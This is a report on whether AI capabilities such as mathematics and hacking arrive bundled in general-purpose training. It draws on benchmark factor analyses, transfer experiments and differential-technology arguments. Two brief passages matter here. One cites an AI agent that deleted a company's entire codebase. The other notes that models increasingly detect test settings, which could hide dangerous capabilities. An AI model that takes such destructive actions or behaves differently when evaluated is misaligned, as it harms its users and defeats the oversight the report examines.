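# Can AI capabilities be advanced selectively? How tightly skills arrive together in general-purpose training

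## What it means for capabilities to be bundled

A general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) model is a computer program that acquires many skills from one training process. The same model may translate a letter, solve an equation and write working software. Nearly everybody wants some of these skills, such as predicting how molecules behave or proving a theorem. Others could do serious harm if misused, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make a biological weapon. Capabilities are bundled when they arrive together, so that work on one also advances the others. How tightly they are bundled, and why, determines whether a developer, a funder or a government can get the capabilities it wants without the rest.

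Capabilities are bundled in some existing systems and not in others. AlphaFold, a model from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins but cannot write an email. A leading chat model can write emails, program, prove theorems and find flaws in software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, notes that models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In a separate competition, an AI agent (a system that uses tools over many steps to pursue a goal) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Developers who trained chat models to program also acquired something close to a hacking tool, which the AlphaFold team did not.

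### How general and specialised models come about

Both kinds of system are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. During training, an algorithm compares the model's output with a target and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, so the model acquires skills that nobody programmed by hand.

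To build a general-purpose model, developers first gather and clean a very large body of text, code and images, much of it from the internet. They may remove some material, including examples that contain dangerous knowledge. They then pretrain the network on billions or trillions of examples. A language model usually learns to predict the next fragment of text, and in doing so it picks up whatever helps with the prediction, such as grammar, chemistry or the habits of programmers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model.

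Post-training refines the base model. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training it on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as a collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, they reward outputs they want and penalise those they do not. Sometimes the reward comes from human preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it comes from a program that tests whether the model has solved a mathematics problem or written correct code, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to success. Finally, developers add software that gives the model memory, a web browser or the ability to run commands.

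The balance between these stages matters for steering which capabilities advance. According to the same survey, improvements before January 2025 came largely from bigger models and more pretraining, and since then they have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Pretraining is hard to aim at one skill. In post-training, developers pick the tasks, so they may be able to advance skills selectively, provided that training on those tasks doesn't also improve other skills.

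A specialised model is one that developers train for a single family of tasks. They can build it from scratch on data from one field, or they can train a general base model further, in which case it starts with the base model's capabilities. The line between specialised and general-purpose models is not sharp. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists AlphaFold 3 in its table of general-purpose systems because people can adapt models of molecular structure to several tasks, such as predicting where a small molecule will bind. Those tasks all belong to one family, however, whereas bundling concerns breadth across unrelated families.

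The wish to advance AI capabilities selectively comes from an older idea about technology in general. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), argued that a ban on a technology with large commercial potential would probably fail, but that people can affect how fast technologies develop and possibly in what order. He called for "differential technological development", which meant slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, in *Differential technology development* (2022), wrote that this approach requires the ability to anticipate a technology's impacts and the ability to intervene in its timing. Bundling threatens the second, because developers can't advance theorem proving before hacking if both come out of the same training run.

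### Six senses of "bundled"

The claim that two capabilities are bundled can mean any of six things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another. The two capabilities might be a wanted one, such as formal mathematics, and an unwanted one, such as breaking into computers.

The weakest claim is that scores on two capabilities correlate across many models, for example, that models which do well in mathematics also do well at hacking. If so, a buyer or regulator who wants a strong mathematician that cannot hack will not find one among existing models. But the correlation is little evidence of what a developer could achieve by trying. Perhaps no developer in the sample had any reason to make a model that was good at one skill and bad at the other. Rich companies may also spend more on everything, which would make the scores correlate even if the two skills were unrelated inside the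 model.

A stronger claim is that the capabilities share a common cause, usually thought to be compute, the amount of calculation used in training. To test this, researchers would hold the data and training method fixed, vary only the compute, and see whether scores in mathematics and hacking both rise. If compute is the common cause, changing it would not separate the two skills. A limit on compute would slow both, and a subsidy would speed up both. Other ways of steering, such as the choice of training data, would remain available. Controlling compute also becomes less effective over time. As *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out, efficiency gains let more and more actors recreate a capability that at first only the largest investors could afford.

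Correlation and common cause are easily confused because people describe both as a model's "intelligence". Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, distinguish them formally. Let f(t) be a model's performance on task t, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's generality is the average of f(t) over tasks drawn from some environment. What they call realism adds the hypothesis that f(t) = g(t, I), where I is a hidden trait of the model and g turns that trait into success on each task. They argue that evaluators can do without the trait, but need both the average and the curve that shows how success declines as tasks get harder. This seems right for measuring breadth, but the hypothesis still matters a great deal for steering which capabilities a model develops. A model with one strong underlying ability and a model that learned a thousand tasks separately could have the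 same average and the same curve, but only the second would let a developer drop a task and expect performance on the rest to stay the same.

Transfer means that training on one task changes performance on another. To test for it, researchers can take two copies of the same model, train one on mathematics, give the other an equal amount of unrelated training or none, and test both on hacking. If the copy trained on mathematics hacks better, the transfer is positive, and a developer cannot use targeted post-training to improve mathematics alone. Transfer can also be negative, which means that training on one task makes the model worse at another. The effect can differ by direction. Training on programming might help a model reason about proofs even if training on proofs does not improve its programming, so each direction needs its own test.

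One skill is a prerequisite for another if a model cannot learn the second without the first in a practical amount of training. This is a stronger claim than saying that the two skills help each other. To show it, researchers would have to leave out whatever teaches the supposed prerequisite, keep all the material on the wanted skill, and find that the model either fails to learn the wanted skill or needs an impractical amount of training to do so. If an unwanted skill is a true prerequisite, a developer cannot omit it without losing the wanted skill too.

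Older technologies show the same kind of dependence. Sandberg, in a chapter also titled *Differential Technology Development*, gives the examples of telescopes, which require clear glass, and the telegraph, which requires electricity. He also discusses the computer, which requires switching components, but relays, vacuum tubes and transistors will all serve, so it depends on a function rather than a particular part. Similarly, the fact that today's builders of some narrow system start from a general language model does not show that they must. They may need only something that the language model happens to supply at low cost. Sandberg also notes that people can sometimes foresee a dependency long before it matters. In 1714, Swedenborg observed that heavier-than-air flying machines would need a motor with enough force for its weight.

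The remaining technical claim is that capabilities share machinery inside the network. In an image model, for example, early layers may detect edges that deeper layers use to recognize both faces and objects. If mathematics and hacking draw on the same internal parts, disabling the parts that support hacking will also damage mathematics, and researchers can test for that. Such sharing would prevent them from removing hacking alone from a finished model. It would not show that the model had to develop shared parts, since a different training history might have produced separate ones.

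Collateral damage doesn't necessarily show that capabilities are bundled, though. Developers already use "unlearning" algorithms to suppress what a model knows about a high-risk subject, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the loss of some beneficial uses as a drawback. That loss might occur because different skills depend on the same mechanisms inside the model. It might equally occur because the same knowledge has both good and bad uses, as knowledge of how a virus spreads helps both vaccine makers and attackers. In that case, even an algorithm that suppressed only the targeted knowledge would cause the same loss.

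Finally, capabilities can be bundled for economic reasons. Developing a leading general system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, and a company recovers that sum by selling one model to programmers, scientists, lawyers and everyone else. Budgets and product lines can show whether revenue from one use pays for progress in another, and whether firms abandon a separable product because it earns too little. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, published in November 2025, notes that efforts to limit certain capabilities can hinder commercial aims, and that strong coding ability is valuable to legitimate customers but can also be misused in cyber attacks. Economic bundling blocks steering that relies on developers' own incentives. Public money or regulation could in principle undo it, though neither could remove a technical prerequisite.

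These claims can hold or fail independently. Suppose every developer removed pathogen data from its training set. Scores in general biology and in pathogen design would then no longer correlate across models, even if a network trained on both would have used the same parts for each. Two skills could also correlate strongly only because developers fund both, even if the skills share no parts inside the network. Arguments about selective advancement often wrongly infer a claim about necessity, which is hard to check and may be false, from the statistical claim, which is easy to check.

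### Capability, propensity and access

All six senses concern what a model can do, not what it tends to do or what people let it do. A developer can change either of those without changing the model's capabilities.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses a definition from the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, under which a system has a capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The word is in quotation marks because the definition does not require a model to have intentions. To apply the definition, evaluators have to remove every obstacle other than inability, so they need good prompts, suitable tools and some way around a trained habit of refusing.

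A propensity is a systematic tendency in behaviour, such as caution, flattery or refusal. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, show that the difference is mathematical as well as verbal. In a standard model of testing, the probability that a system with capability θ succeeds on a task of difficulty b is

P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where a sets how sharply success depends on the gap, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. More capability always helps. For propensities they replace the single difficulty with a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and multiply two such curves:

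P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

θ is the strength of the tendency, and A is a constant that scales the peak to 1. The curve is shaped like a hill because too little or too much of the tendency leads to failure. In one example from Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, a system chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average, these options pay $10, $15 and $5. A reckless system gambles on the $500 and an over-cautious one takes the $10, though both may be able to calculate that the 50% chance of $30 pays the most on average. When the researchers shifted such tendencies in six families of language models, capability and propensity together predicted performance better than either did alone.

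A test score alone therefore reflects both what a model can do and what it tends to do, so anyone looking for selective advancement can misread it. A model that scores near zero on a hacking test may be unable to hack, or it may have learned to decline. In the second case, its developer has still advanced the hazardous skill. Such misreadings have become harder to avoid. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, which could let dangerous capabilities go undetected.

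Access covers the tools a model can reach, the people who can use it and the degree of human oversight. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with EU law, lists risk sources in all three categories. It names fourteen capabilities, including offensive cyber skill and long-horizon planning; ten propensities, including "lawlessness" and a tendency to hallucinate; and thirteen other sources, including access to tools, release strategy and human oversight. The right category is not always obvious. The Code lists "lack of performance reliability" as a propensity, but under Harding and Sharadin's definition, a system that cannot succeed reliably lacks the capability.

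Restricting what a model can access can prevent harm without changing the model. In July 2025 an AI agent deleted a software company's entire codebase. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites this case in support of sandboxing, which means confining an agent to an environment where its actions cannot reach anything important. A proper sandbox would have protected the codebase even from an equally skilled and rash agent.

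Refusals and restricted access can do a lot to prevent harm, but they are less effective for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Users can strip out the safeguards more easily, run the model where nobody monitors it, and keep it after the developer decides to withdraw it. The case for holding back the capability itself is therefore strongest for these models, because the harm a user can do with one is limited mostly by what the model is able to do.

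Sometimes one capability has two uses, and no choice of training data will split it. Finding a flaw in a program takes largely the same search whether the goal is to repair the flaw or exploit it. Google's Big Sleep agent, which helps security researchers find unknown flaws, reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one in 2025. Writing the attack that exploits the flaw and carrying it through a defended network are further skills, and one can ask the six questions again about those.

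### Narrow does not mean harmless

A specialised model can be more dangerous than a general one, because narrowness limits the range of things a system can do but not how much damage it can do within that range. A model that only designed pathogens, for example, would be as narrow as AlphaFold and far more hazardous than most chatbots.

The example is realistic. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) covers both ordinary language models and models that learn from genetic and protein sequences. It describes how AI-enabled design can help change a pathogen's traits or its interaction with the immune system. An analysis that the review discusses found no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and how accessible the tool was.

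*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* distinguishes autonomy, generality and intelligence within a domain, and holds that developers can limit each of them. The imagined pathogen designer has little autonomy or generality, and is dangerous only because of its strength in one domain. A person would still have to want the design and make the organism, so narrowness does prevent some kinds of harm, especially those in which a system acts by itself.

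According to a guess in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), most dangerous capabilities will appear first in large general models, but a few may appear first in highly specialised models that need little compute. If that is right, rules that apply only above some level of training compute would miss those few.

### Selective advancement as a matter of degree

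Selective advancement means raising a chosen capability while another stays level or rises much less than it would have under ordinary development. Requiring that the other capability not move at all would be too strict. A before-and-after comparison can mislead in either direction because it doesn't account for what would have happened under ordinary development.

Suppose a model starts with 40 points on a mathematics test and 20 on a hacking test. Ordinary development would raise those scores to 80 and 60, but a programme meant to limit hacking raises them to 76 and 28. The programme is selective even though hacking rose by 8 points, because it kept 36 of the 40 points of progress available in mathematics (90%) and only 8 of the 40 in hacking (20%). If it had raised the scores to 60 and 40, it would have kept half the progress in each, which is a general slowdown. And if hacking would have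 stopped at 28 without the programme, the programme deserves no credit for the low score.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) proposes that safety researchers show that their work improves the balance between safety and general capabilities, because work meant to improve safety often advances both. For example, making a model more truthful can partly mean making it more accurate, which is a gain in general capability.

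The percentages depend on the quality of the tests. A benchmark point can represent more skill in one part of the scale than in another, so 8 points near the top of a hacking test could matter more than 30 near the bottom. For a hazardous skill, it may matter most whether a model crosses some threshold, such as enabling a novice to do what previously took an expert. A large proportional reduction in the skill then does little good if the model still crosses that threshold.

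A comparison of selective and ordinary development should also include cost. In the recitals of the EU's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories acknowledge that reducing biosecurity risk without unduly reducing useful biomedical capability takes more technical effort than blunter methods. If a selective programme needs several times the budget to match ordinary development, competitors may decline to fund one. Their choice matters because one company's selectivity may not extend to the whole industry. If a company completely holds back a hazardous skill in its own model and a rival releases the same skill a month later, the company has advanced its model selectively but delayed the skill's release by only a month.

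## Do models that are better at one thing tend to be better at everything?

Models that are better at one thing are mostly better at other things too. Among existing language models, high scores in mathematics usually go with high scores in programming, science and reading, and a single number per model predicts many of that model's results fairly well. This supports bundling in the weakest of its six senses, correlation across models.

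### How researchers find a general factor

Researchers start with a table of scores that has one row per model and one column per benchmark (a standard test with fixed questions and a scoring rule). For any two columns they calculate a correlation, a number from −1 to 1. At 1 the two scores rise together in a perfect straight line, at 0 they have no linear relation, and at −1 one falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call it a positive manifold when every pair of tests correlates positively.

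Principal component analysis compresses the table. The analyst rescales each benchmark so that all have the same variance (a measure of how widely scores spread), then finds the weighted sum of benchmarks that varies most from model to model. That sum is the first principal component. The second is the weighted sum that captures most of the remaining variance while staying uncorrelated with the first. If k benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, and r is not negative, the first component holds this share of the total variance:

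(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

The first principal component explains 77% of the variance in scores on five benchmarks that all correlate with each other at 0.71, and 20% on five unrelated benchmarks. Studies use different numbers of tests, so the shares they report are not strictly comparable.

Factor analysis starts from a hypothesis about where the scores came from. In the simplest version, with one hidden factor,

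x = λf + e,

where x is a model's rescaled score on a test, f is the model's standing on the factor, λ is the test's "loading" (how strongly the test depends on the factor), and e is whatever is peculiar to that test, such as odd formatting or mistakes in the answer key. This hypothesis predicts that two tests will correlate at the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.8 and 0.9 imply a correlation of 0.72. The analyst looks for loadings that reproduce the observed correlations, and adds a second factor if one cannot do it. Principal components have no separate place for test-specific error, so some of it ends up in the components.

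*From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) applies factor analysis to language models and describes the analogy with human testing as mathematical rather than cognitive. A factor summarises which models score well together, but it does not show whether anything inside the models corresponds to it.

### One factor or three

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, downloaded the results of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a public repository, and removed near-duplicates until 591 remained. They analysed 12 tests, including school arithmetic, commonsense reasoning and specialist knowledge, and found a strong general factor along with a smaller one for knowledge and reading. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, reports that the average correlation between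 Ilić and Gignac's tests was 0.73 and that the general factor explained 65.6% of the variance. Both figures are higher than those Ilić and Gignac give for humans, about 0.45 to 0.50 and 40% to 50%, so by this measure abilities are more closely linked across models than across people.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) later found an even simpler pattern in the scores of 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks, reported in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

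Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, reached a different answer using 29 models and 27 tasks. The average correlation was 0.56, and three factors described the scores best: comprehension (33% of the variance), language modelling (31%) and reasoning (17%). The sample was small for this method, and the factor model fitted poorly, scoring 0.70 on a standard index of fit. According to Kearns, social scientists usually want at least 0.90.

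These results conflict less than they seem to. Burnell and colleagues included tasks that measure how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and those tasks formed their own factor. Their factors also correlated with one another, at 0.51 for comprehension and reasoning, so they could share a broader general factor. The number of factors an analyst finds depends partly on which tests they include and how detailed a description they want.

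Instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, was correlated with better reasoning (0.44) and worse language modelling (−0.50). This is the researchers' most interesting result for steering, because it links a choice in post-training to a gain in one ability and a loss in another. But they compared finished models from different companies, which differed in many other ways. The loss may also partly reflect a change in propensity, since a model trained to answer questions no longer tends to continue a random tweet in its author's style.

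Some skills may barely follow the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten recent models visual puzzles that involve finding the missing figure in a grid. Scores on these correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. This is weak evidence, because with so few models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. Several of the same models also did badly on a task that involved searching through boxes when they saw the boxes as images. On one version, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 with images alone and 0.99 when the researchers added text, though the text contained no new information about the state of the task. A set of tests made up mostly of written questions could miss this unevenness.

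### The Epoch Capabilities Index and "Claudiness"

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, looked for the same pattern in 15 benchmarks from its own collection. It used rank correlations, which compare the order of the models instead of their raw scores. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

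Even so, a correlation of 0.68 means that a model's rank on one test accounts for only about 46% of the variance in its rank on the other (0.68² ≈ 0.46).

Epoch AI also warns that the range of release dates affects these numbers. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Another benchmark covers only models released since December 2024, so their order is more likely to depend on what each company worked on. Some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common, so individual correlations are noisy.

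The high correlations are Epoch AI's reason for summarising each model with one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They model the score of model m on benchmark b as

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is the same S-shaped function as before. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The method lets researchers compare models that never took the same test, provided that enough other models link the tests together. They fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

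The index is not independent evidence that capability has one dimension, because Ho and colleagues assumed a single dimension for simplicity and say that the assumption is false. The equation's errors are more useful evidence. Anthropic's Claude models tended to score higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and several scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the two companies optimised for different things.

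Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to study these deviations. The first component explained about half the variance and gave positive weight to all the main benchmarks. The second gave positive weight to agentic tasks, such as operating a computer or doing office work, and negative weight to tests of video understanding, visual physics and the hardest research mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this second component were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness".

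The second component was only borderline significant when compared with random data. The analyst had also filled gaps in the table with estimates from similar models, which could strengthen any existing pattern. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the component describes the priorities of those years. The component shows a difference in emphasis between companies, but it is too weak to show that agency is a separate dimension of capability.

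In 2026 another group of researchers extended the index by scoring each model on four abilities instead of one. They named these fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering (mostly older tests that models have nearly mastered). The extended version predicted held-out scores better than a single number did. However, the researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible pairings of model and benchmark. Repeated runs produced different sets of abilities until the researchers added assumptions, such as that a new release in a model family usually improves on the last.

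Splitting general capability into four parts did not separate dangerous science from useful science among the models that developers have built so far. Tests of knowledge relevant to chemical and biological weapons helped define the same ability as graduate-level science questions and research mathematics.

### Removing release date and model size

If models get better at everything mainly because they are newer or bigger, the correlations should shrink once researchers control for date and size. Two studies have tried this, and both still found a substantial common factor.

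Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores for 39 models, though only 19 had results on all five main benchmarks. A single component explained 90% of the variance in scores. When Krakauer subtracted from each score the value predicted by a linear time trend, that share fell to 77%, but all the correlations between benchmarks stayed positive. Models that scored above the trend on one benchmark still tended to score above it on the others.

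The evidence for the "fall" in the title is weaker. On a battery of four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It explained 80% among seven models from the next six months and 64% among four later models, which included the first ones trained to reason at length before answering. Companies may well have begun to specialise, but four models are too few to show it, as Krakauer acknowledges, and the statistical tests did not confirm a second factor in any period.

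Krakauer also argues that the general factor conceals trade-offs. After the first component was removed from the five-benchmark table, the ten remaining correlations averaged −0.24, and seven were negative. He takes this as evidence that progress in one ability comes with losses in another. But the arithmetic of removing the component would produce nearly the same average. When a component weights five tests almost equally, as this one did, each model's leftover scores must add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above its own average on some tests must be below it on others. If the leftover scores also vary by similar amounts across tests, their average correlation will be close to −1/4, even if no skill interferes with another. The pattern among individual pairs may still be meaningful. For example, competition mathematics stayed positively correlated with graduate-level science, as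 did school arithmetic with programming.

Kearns controlled for model size instead of date, using 4,395 open models and 19 tasks from a single benchmark of difficult reasoning problems. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. Kearns then fitted a curve for each task that predicted a model's score from its number of parameters, subtracted the predicted scores from the actual ones, and correlated the remainders. The average fell to 0.48, three quarters of its original value, so size explained only part of the correlation.

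Kearns concludes that the general factor is mainly a stand-in for size. An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. A version that took size into account produced three main factors instead, with 41%, 36% and 14%. But for that version Kearns had also stretched the scores to allow for S-shaped growth, and the stretching alone split the dominant factor into 41%, 37% and 14%. The split therefore seems to come from the stretching, and is little evidence about the role of size.

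The correlation that remains after these adjustments could still come from compute. Parameter count and release date are incomplete measures of compute, because a developer can train two models of the same size on very different amounts of data, and companies release small and large models in the same month. Better data and more skilled engineers would also raise many scores together. Neither study shows that a single ability inside the model causes the correlation.

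### From correlation to inseparability

Epoch AI describes two kinds of world that would produce nearly the same table of scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise it. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated and have to be improved separately, but developers improve them all because customers want models that can do everything. AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players and could do nothing else, fits the contingent world. Early language models fit the deep one, since training them on general web text improved their results on many tasks that had previously needed specialised systems.

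A hypothetical case shows how strongly scores on two skills can correlate even when the skills are unrelated. Suppose mathematics and hacking share nothing inside a model, and the score on each depends only on the compute used to train it. One unit of compute gives a score of 20, and each doubling adds 10 points. A developer releases five generations of models, doubling the total compute each time and splitting it evenly between the two skills. Chance shifts some of the scores by a point.

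| Generation | Compute on each skill | Mathematics | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 21 | 19 |
| 2 | 2 | 29 | 31 |
| 3 | 4 | 41 | 40 |
| 4 | 8 | 50 | 49 |
| 5 | 16 | 59 | 61 |

The two skills correlate at 0.99, even though this developer could have dropped either one at any time without affecting the other.

Suppose that two laboratories each train two models, each with the fifth generation's budget of 32 units. The first laboratory favors mathematics. One of its models gets 24 units of mathematics and 8 of hacking, and scores 66 and 50. Its other model gets 28 and 4, and scores 68 and 40. The second laboratory favors hacking and reverses these splits. Across the four models, the correlation between the two scores is −0.94, although the skills are as unrelated as they were before. The correlation changed sign because the budget varied between the generations, whereas only its division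 varied between the laboratories. If all nine models were put in one table, the correlation would be 0.50, and the four specialists would look like noise around a general trend.

Real skills are probably not this independent, and training on one may well help the other. The example shows only that scores on two skills can have a correlation close to 1 even if the skills are unconnected. Real tables of scores resemble the five generations more than the two laboratories, because budgets have grown enormously and most large developers want a model that does everything.

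A low correlation doesn't show that skills are separable either. A model must be able to read a written mathematics problem to solve it. But nearly all leading models read ordinary English very well, so their scores on an easy reading test would hardly vary and could not correlate strongly with anything, including mathematics scores.

Psychologists have had a similar argument about people for more than a century. Krakauer notes that critics since Godfrey Thomson in 1916 have accepted the general factor as a statistical regularity but doubted that it is a cause. In Thomson's account, each test draws on a sample of many small mental processes, and tests correlate because their samples overlap. If models work the same way, a developer could separate two skills to the extent that they draw on different processes, but could not infer that extent from the size of the general factor.

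Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding and agentic work, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data also suggests a contingent world, since in a fully deep world they would have less reason to buy data for each industry. But Epoch AI grants that they might buy it even if each purchase also improved performance elsewhere. It suggests testing models on an unusual task that no developer has trained for, and checking whether the scores follow general capability. Such a task is hard for outsiders to identify because they don't know what the training data contained.

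### Safety tests that follow general capability

The same statistics can show whether safety work has achieved anything separate from ordinary progress. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety benchmarks with measures of general capability across dozens of models. Many of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with both general capability and training compute. A company could therefore train a larger model in the usual way and present the resulting rise in safety scores as progress on safety, which is the practice the title refers to. The paper proposes that safety research pursue goals that are empirically separable from general advances in capability.

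This is a good rule for deciding who deserves credit, but a weaker guide to what is possible. A correlation across released models reflects what developers have done so far. Even if a safety property has always risen with capability, work aimed at it alone might still improve it, and developers might likewise be able to hold back a hazardous skill that has followed the same pattern.

### What a general factor means for steering

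A general factor is most useful for forecasting what ordinary development will produce. If a new model does much better than its predecessors in mathematics and science, a regulator should expect it to be better at hacking too, and should test for that before anyone releases it. The forecast can't replace the test because, with correlations around 0.7, many models will be well above or below the level predicted from their general score. A screening rule based only on a general index would miss some of the models with more hazardous skill than expected, which are the ones that matter most.

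The general factor describes what happens under the usual training recipe, in which more compute, more data and a broad mix of tasks improve nearly every skill. The correlations are weak evidence about other recipes, including any that a developer might use to advance one skill alone. Companies seem to have produced the known deviations from this pattern, such as Claude's strength in software and weakness in vision, by caring more about some products than others. If so, a deliberate effort could probably make two skills diverge further than these deviations suggest. How far a particular pair would diverge is a causal question, so answering it requires experiments on transfer.

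## Does training on one task improve another?

Training a model on one task often improves its performance on others, but sometimes it has no effect or makes performance worse. The effect depends on the training method, what the model already knows, and how similar the tasks are.

### How to measure transfer

Researchers measure transfer by training one copy of a model with the data in question and a second copy without it. From mathematics to programming, the transfer is

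T = S(with) − S(without),

where S is the programming score. Whether T is positive or negative, it counts as zero transfer if it is no bigger than the difference that chance produces between two runs of identical training.

Researchers also have to decide what the second copy does instead. If it trains for less time, the first copy may do better only because it trained longer. If both have the same total budget, the second copy trains on more of the other material, and T measures whether mathematics is a better use of the budget than that material. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, made both kinds of comparison for programming code. In their "competitive" setting, code replaced ordinary text, and in their "additive" setting, they kept all the text and added code. The competitive setting matches the choice facing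 a developer with a fixed budget. The additive setting better shows whether code itself does harm, because no text is removed to make room for it.

An older approach measures transfer in units of data. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, pretrained small models on English text and then fine-tuned them on Python, a programming language. They asked how much extra Python a model without the pretraining would have needed to predict Python equally well, and called this amount the "effective data transferred". For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, it was about 1,000 times the Python the model had actually seen, or roughly 300 million characters. They summarised their results with the formula

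D_T = k · (D_F)^α · N^β,

where D_T is the effective data transferred, D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data and N is the number of parameters. For English to Python, they estimated k at 19,000, α at 0.18 and β at 0.38. The formula is only a rough fit, and for the same example it gives about half the amount they read off the graph. It implies that a model ten times larger gets about 2.4 times as much from the same pretraining.

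In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, pretraining on English helped most when Python data was scarce. When Python data was plentiful, the smallest models did worse after pretraining on English than when trained on Python from the start, an effect that Hernandez and colleagues called "ossification". So transfer between the same two subjects can help or hurt, depending on the amount of data. The paper measured only how well models predict text, not whether they could write working programs.

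*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses a related quantity, the transfer gap, which determines how efficient fine-tuning would be even after unlimited pretraining on the other material. A large gap between two skills helps a developer who wants one without the other, because the unwanted skill would still need its own data.

### Code data and reasoning

Many developers believe that training on code improves a model's ability to reason. If they are right, leaving code out of the training data to keep a model from learning to program would also make it much worse at reasoning.

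Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, tested this by pretraining 64 models with either 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters. In one experiment, they trained six of the smaller models on 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) each, with code making up between 0% and 100% of the total. The model with 25% code did best on tests of reasoning in ordinary language, scoring 3.4% higher than the model with none (a relative gain, like a rise from 50 points to 51.7). The model trained only on code scored 18.3% lower than the model with none. Factual knowledge fell as the share of code grew, by 3.4% at 25% code and by 31% at 75%.

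The order of the training data mattered more than the share of code in it. A model trained first on code and then mostly on text scored 8.8% higher on reasoning than a text-only model with the same total training budget. A model that started with an equal mix of code and text scored 8.2% higher than the text-only model.

These results are fairly encouraging for selective advancement, because the model trained without code scored zero on programming but only about 3% below the best mixture on reasoning. However, models this small can't do the long, difficult reasoning that current systems can, and leaving out code could hurt that kind of reasoning more.

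Petty and colleagues found that training on code helps with some tasks and harms others. They trained models of 374 million parameters on at least 132 billion tokens, five models for each mixture of code and text. Code improved arithmetic and the translation of sentences into a formal notation. On the task where it helped most, the trend line rose by 15 to 17 percentage points between no code and all code. Code lowered performance on tests of word structure, general knowledge and turning active sentences into passive ones, even when it was added without removing any text. When code replaced text, more code improved the best results on a broad set of multiple-choice tasks and widened the spread between tasks, but the change in the average was not statistically significant.

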